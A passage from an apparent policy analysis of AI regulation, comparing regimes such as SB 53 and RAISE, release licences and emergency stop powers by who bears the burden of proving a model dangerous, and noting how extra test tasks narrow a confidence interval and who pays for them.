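| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer publishes a summary and follows its own framework | The state can seek a penalty | The developer publishes its own interpretation | The state, to show a violation |
| A licence to release, as in MONITOR | No approval | No approval | Depends on the standard for approval | Mainly the developer |
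| An emergency power to stop a model | The government can stop it | The government needs other evidence of danger | Probably too weak to justify an order | The government |
| Rule-making | Supports a new rule | The agency needs other reasons | Each side cites it | The agency |

The burden of proof also determines who pays for better evidence. If the test were extended by 60 tasks and the model solved 30 of the total 100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval would fall from 45% to just below 40%. A developer that can release the model unless the government proves that it shouldn't has no reason to run the extra tasks, so the government would have to pay for them and get access to the model.
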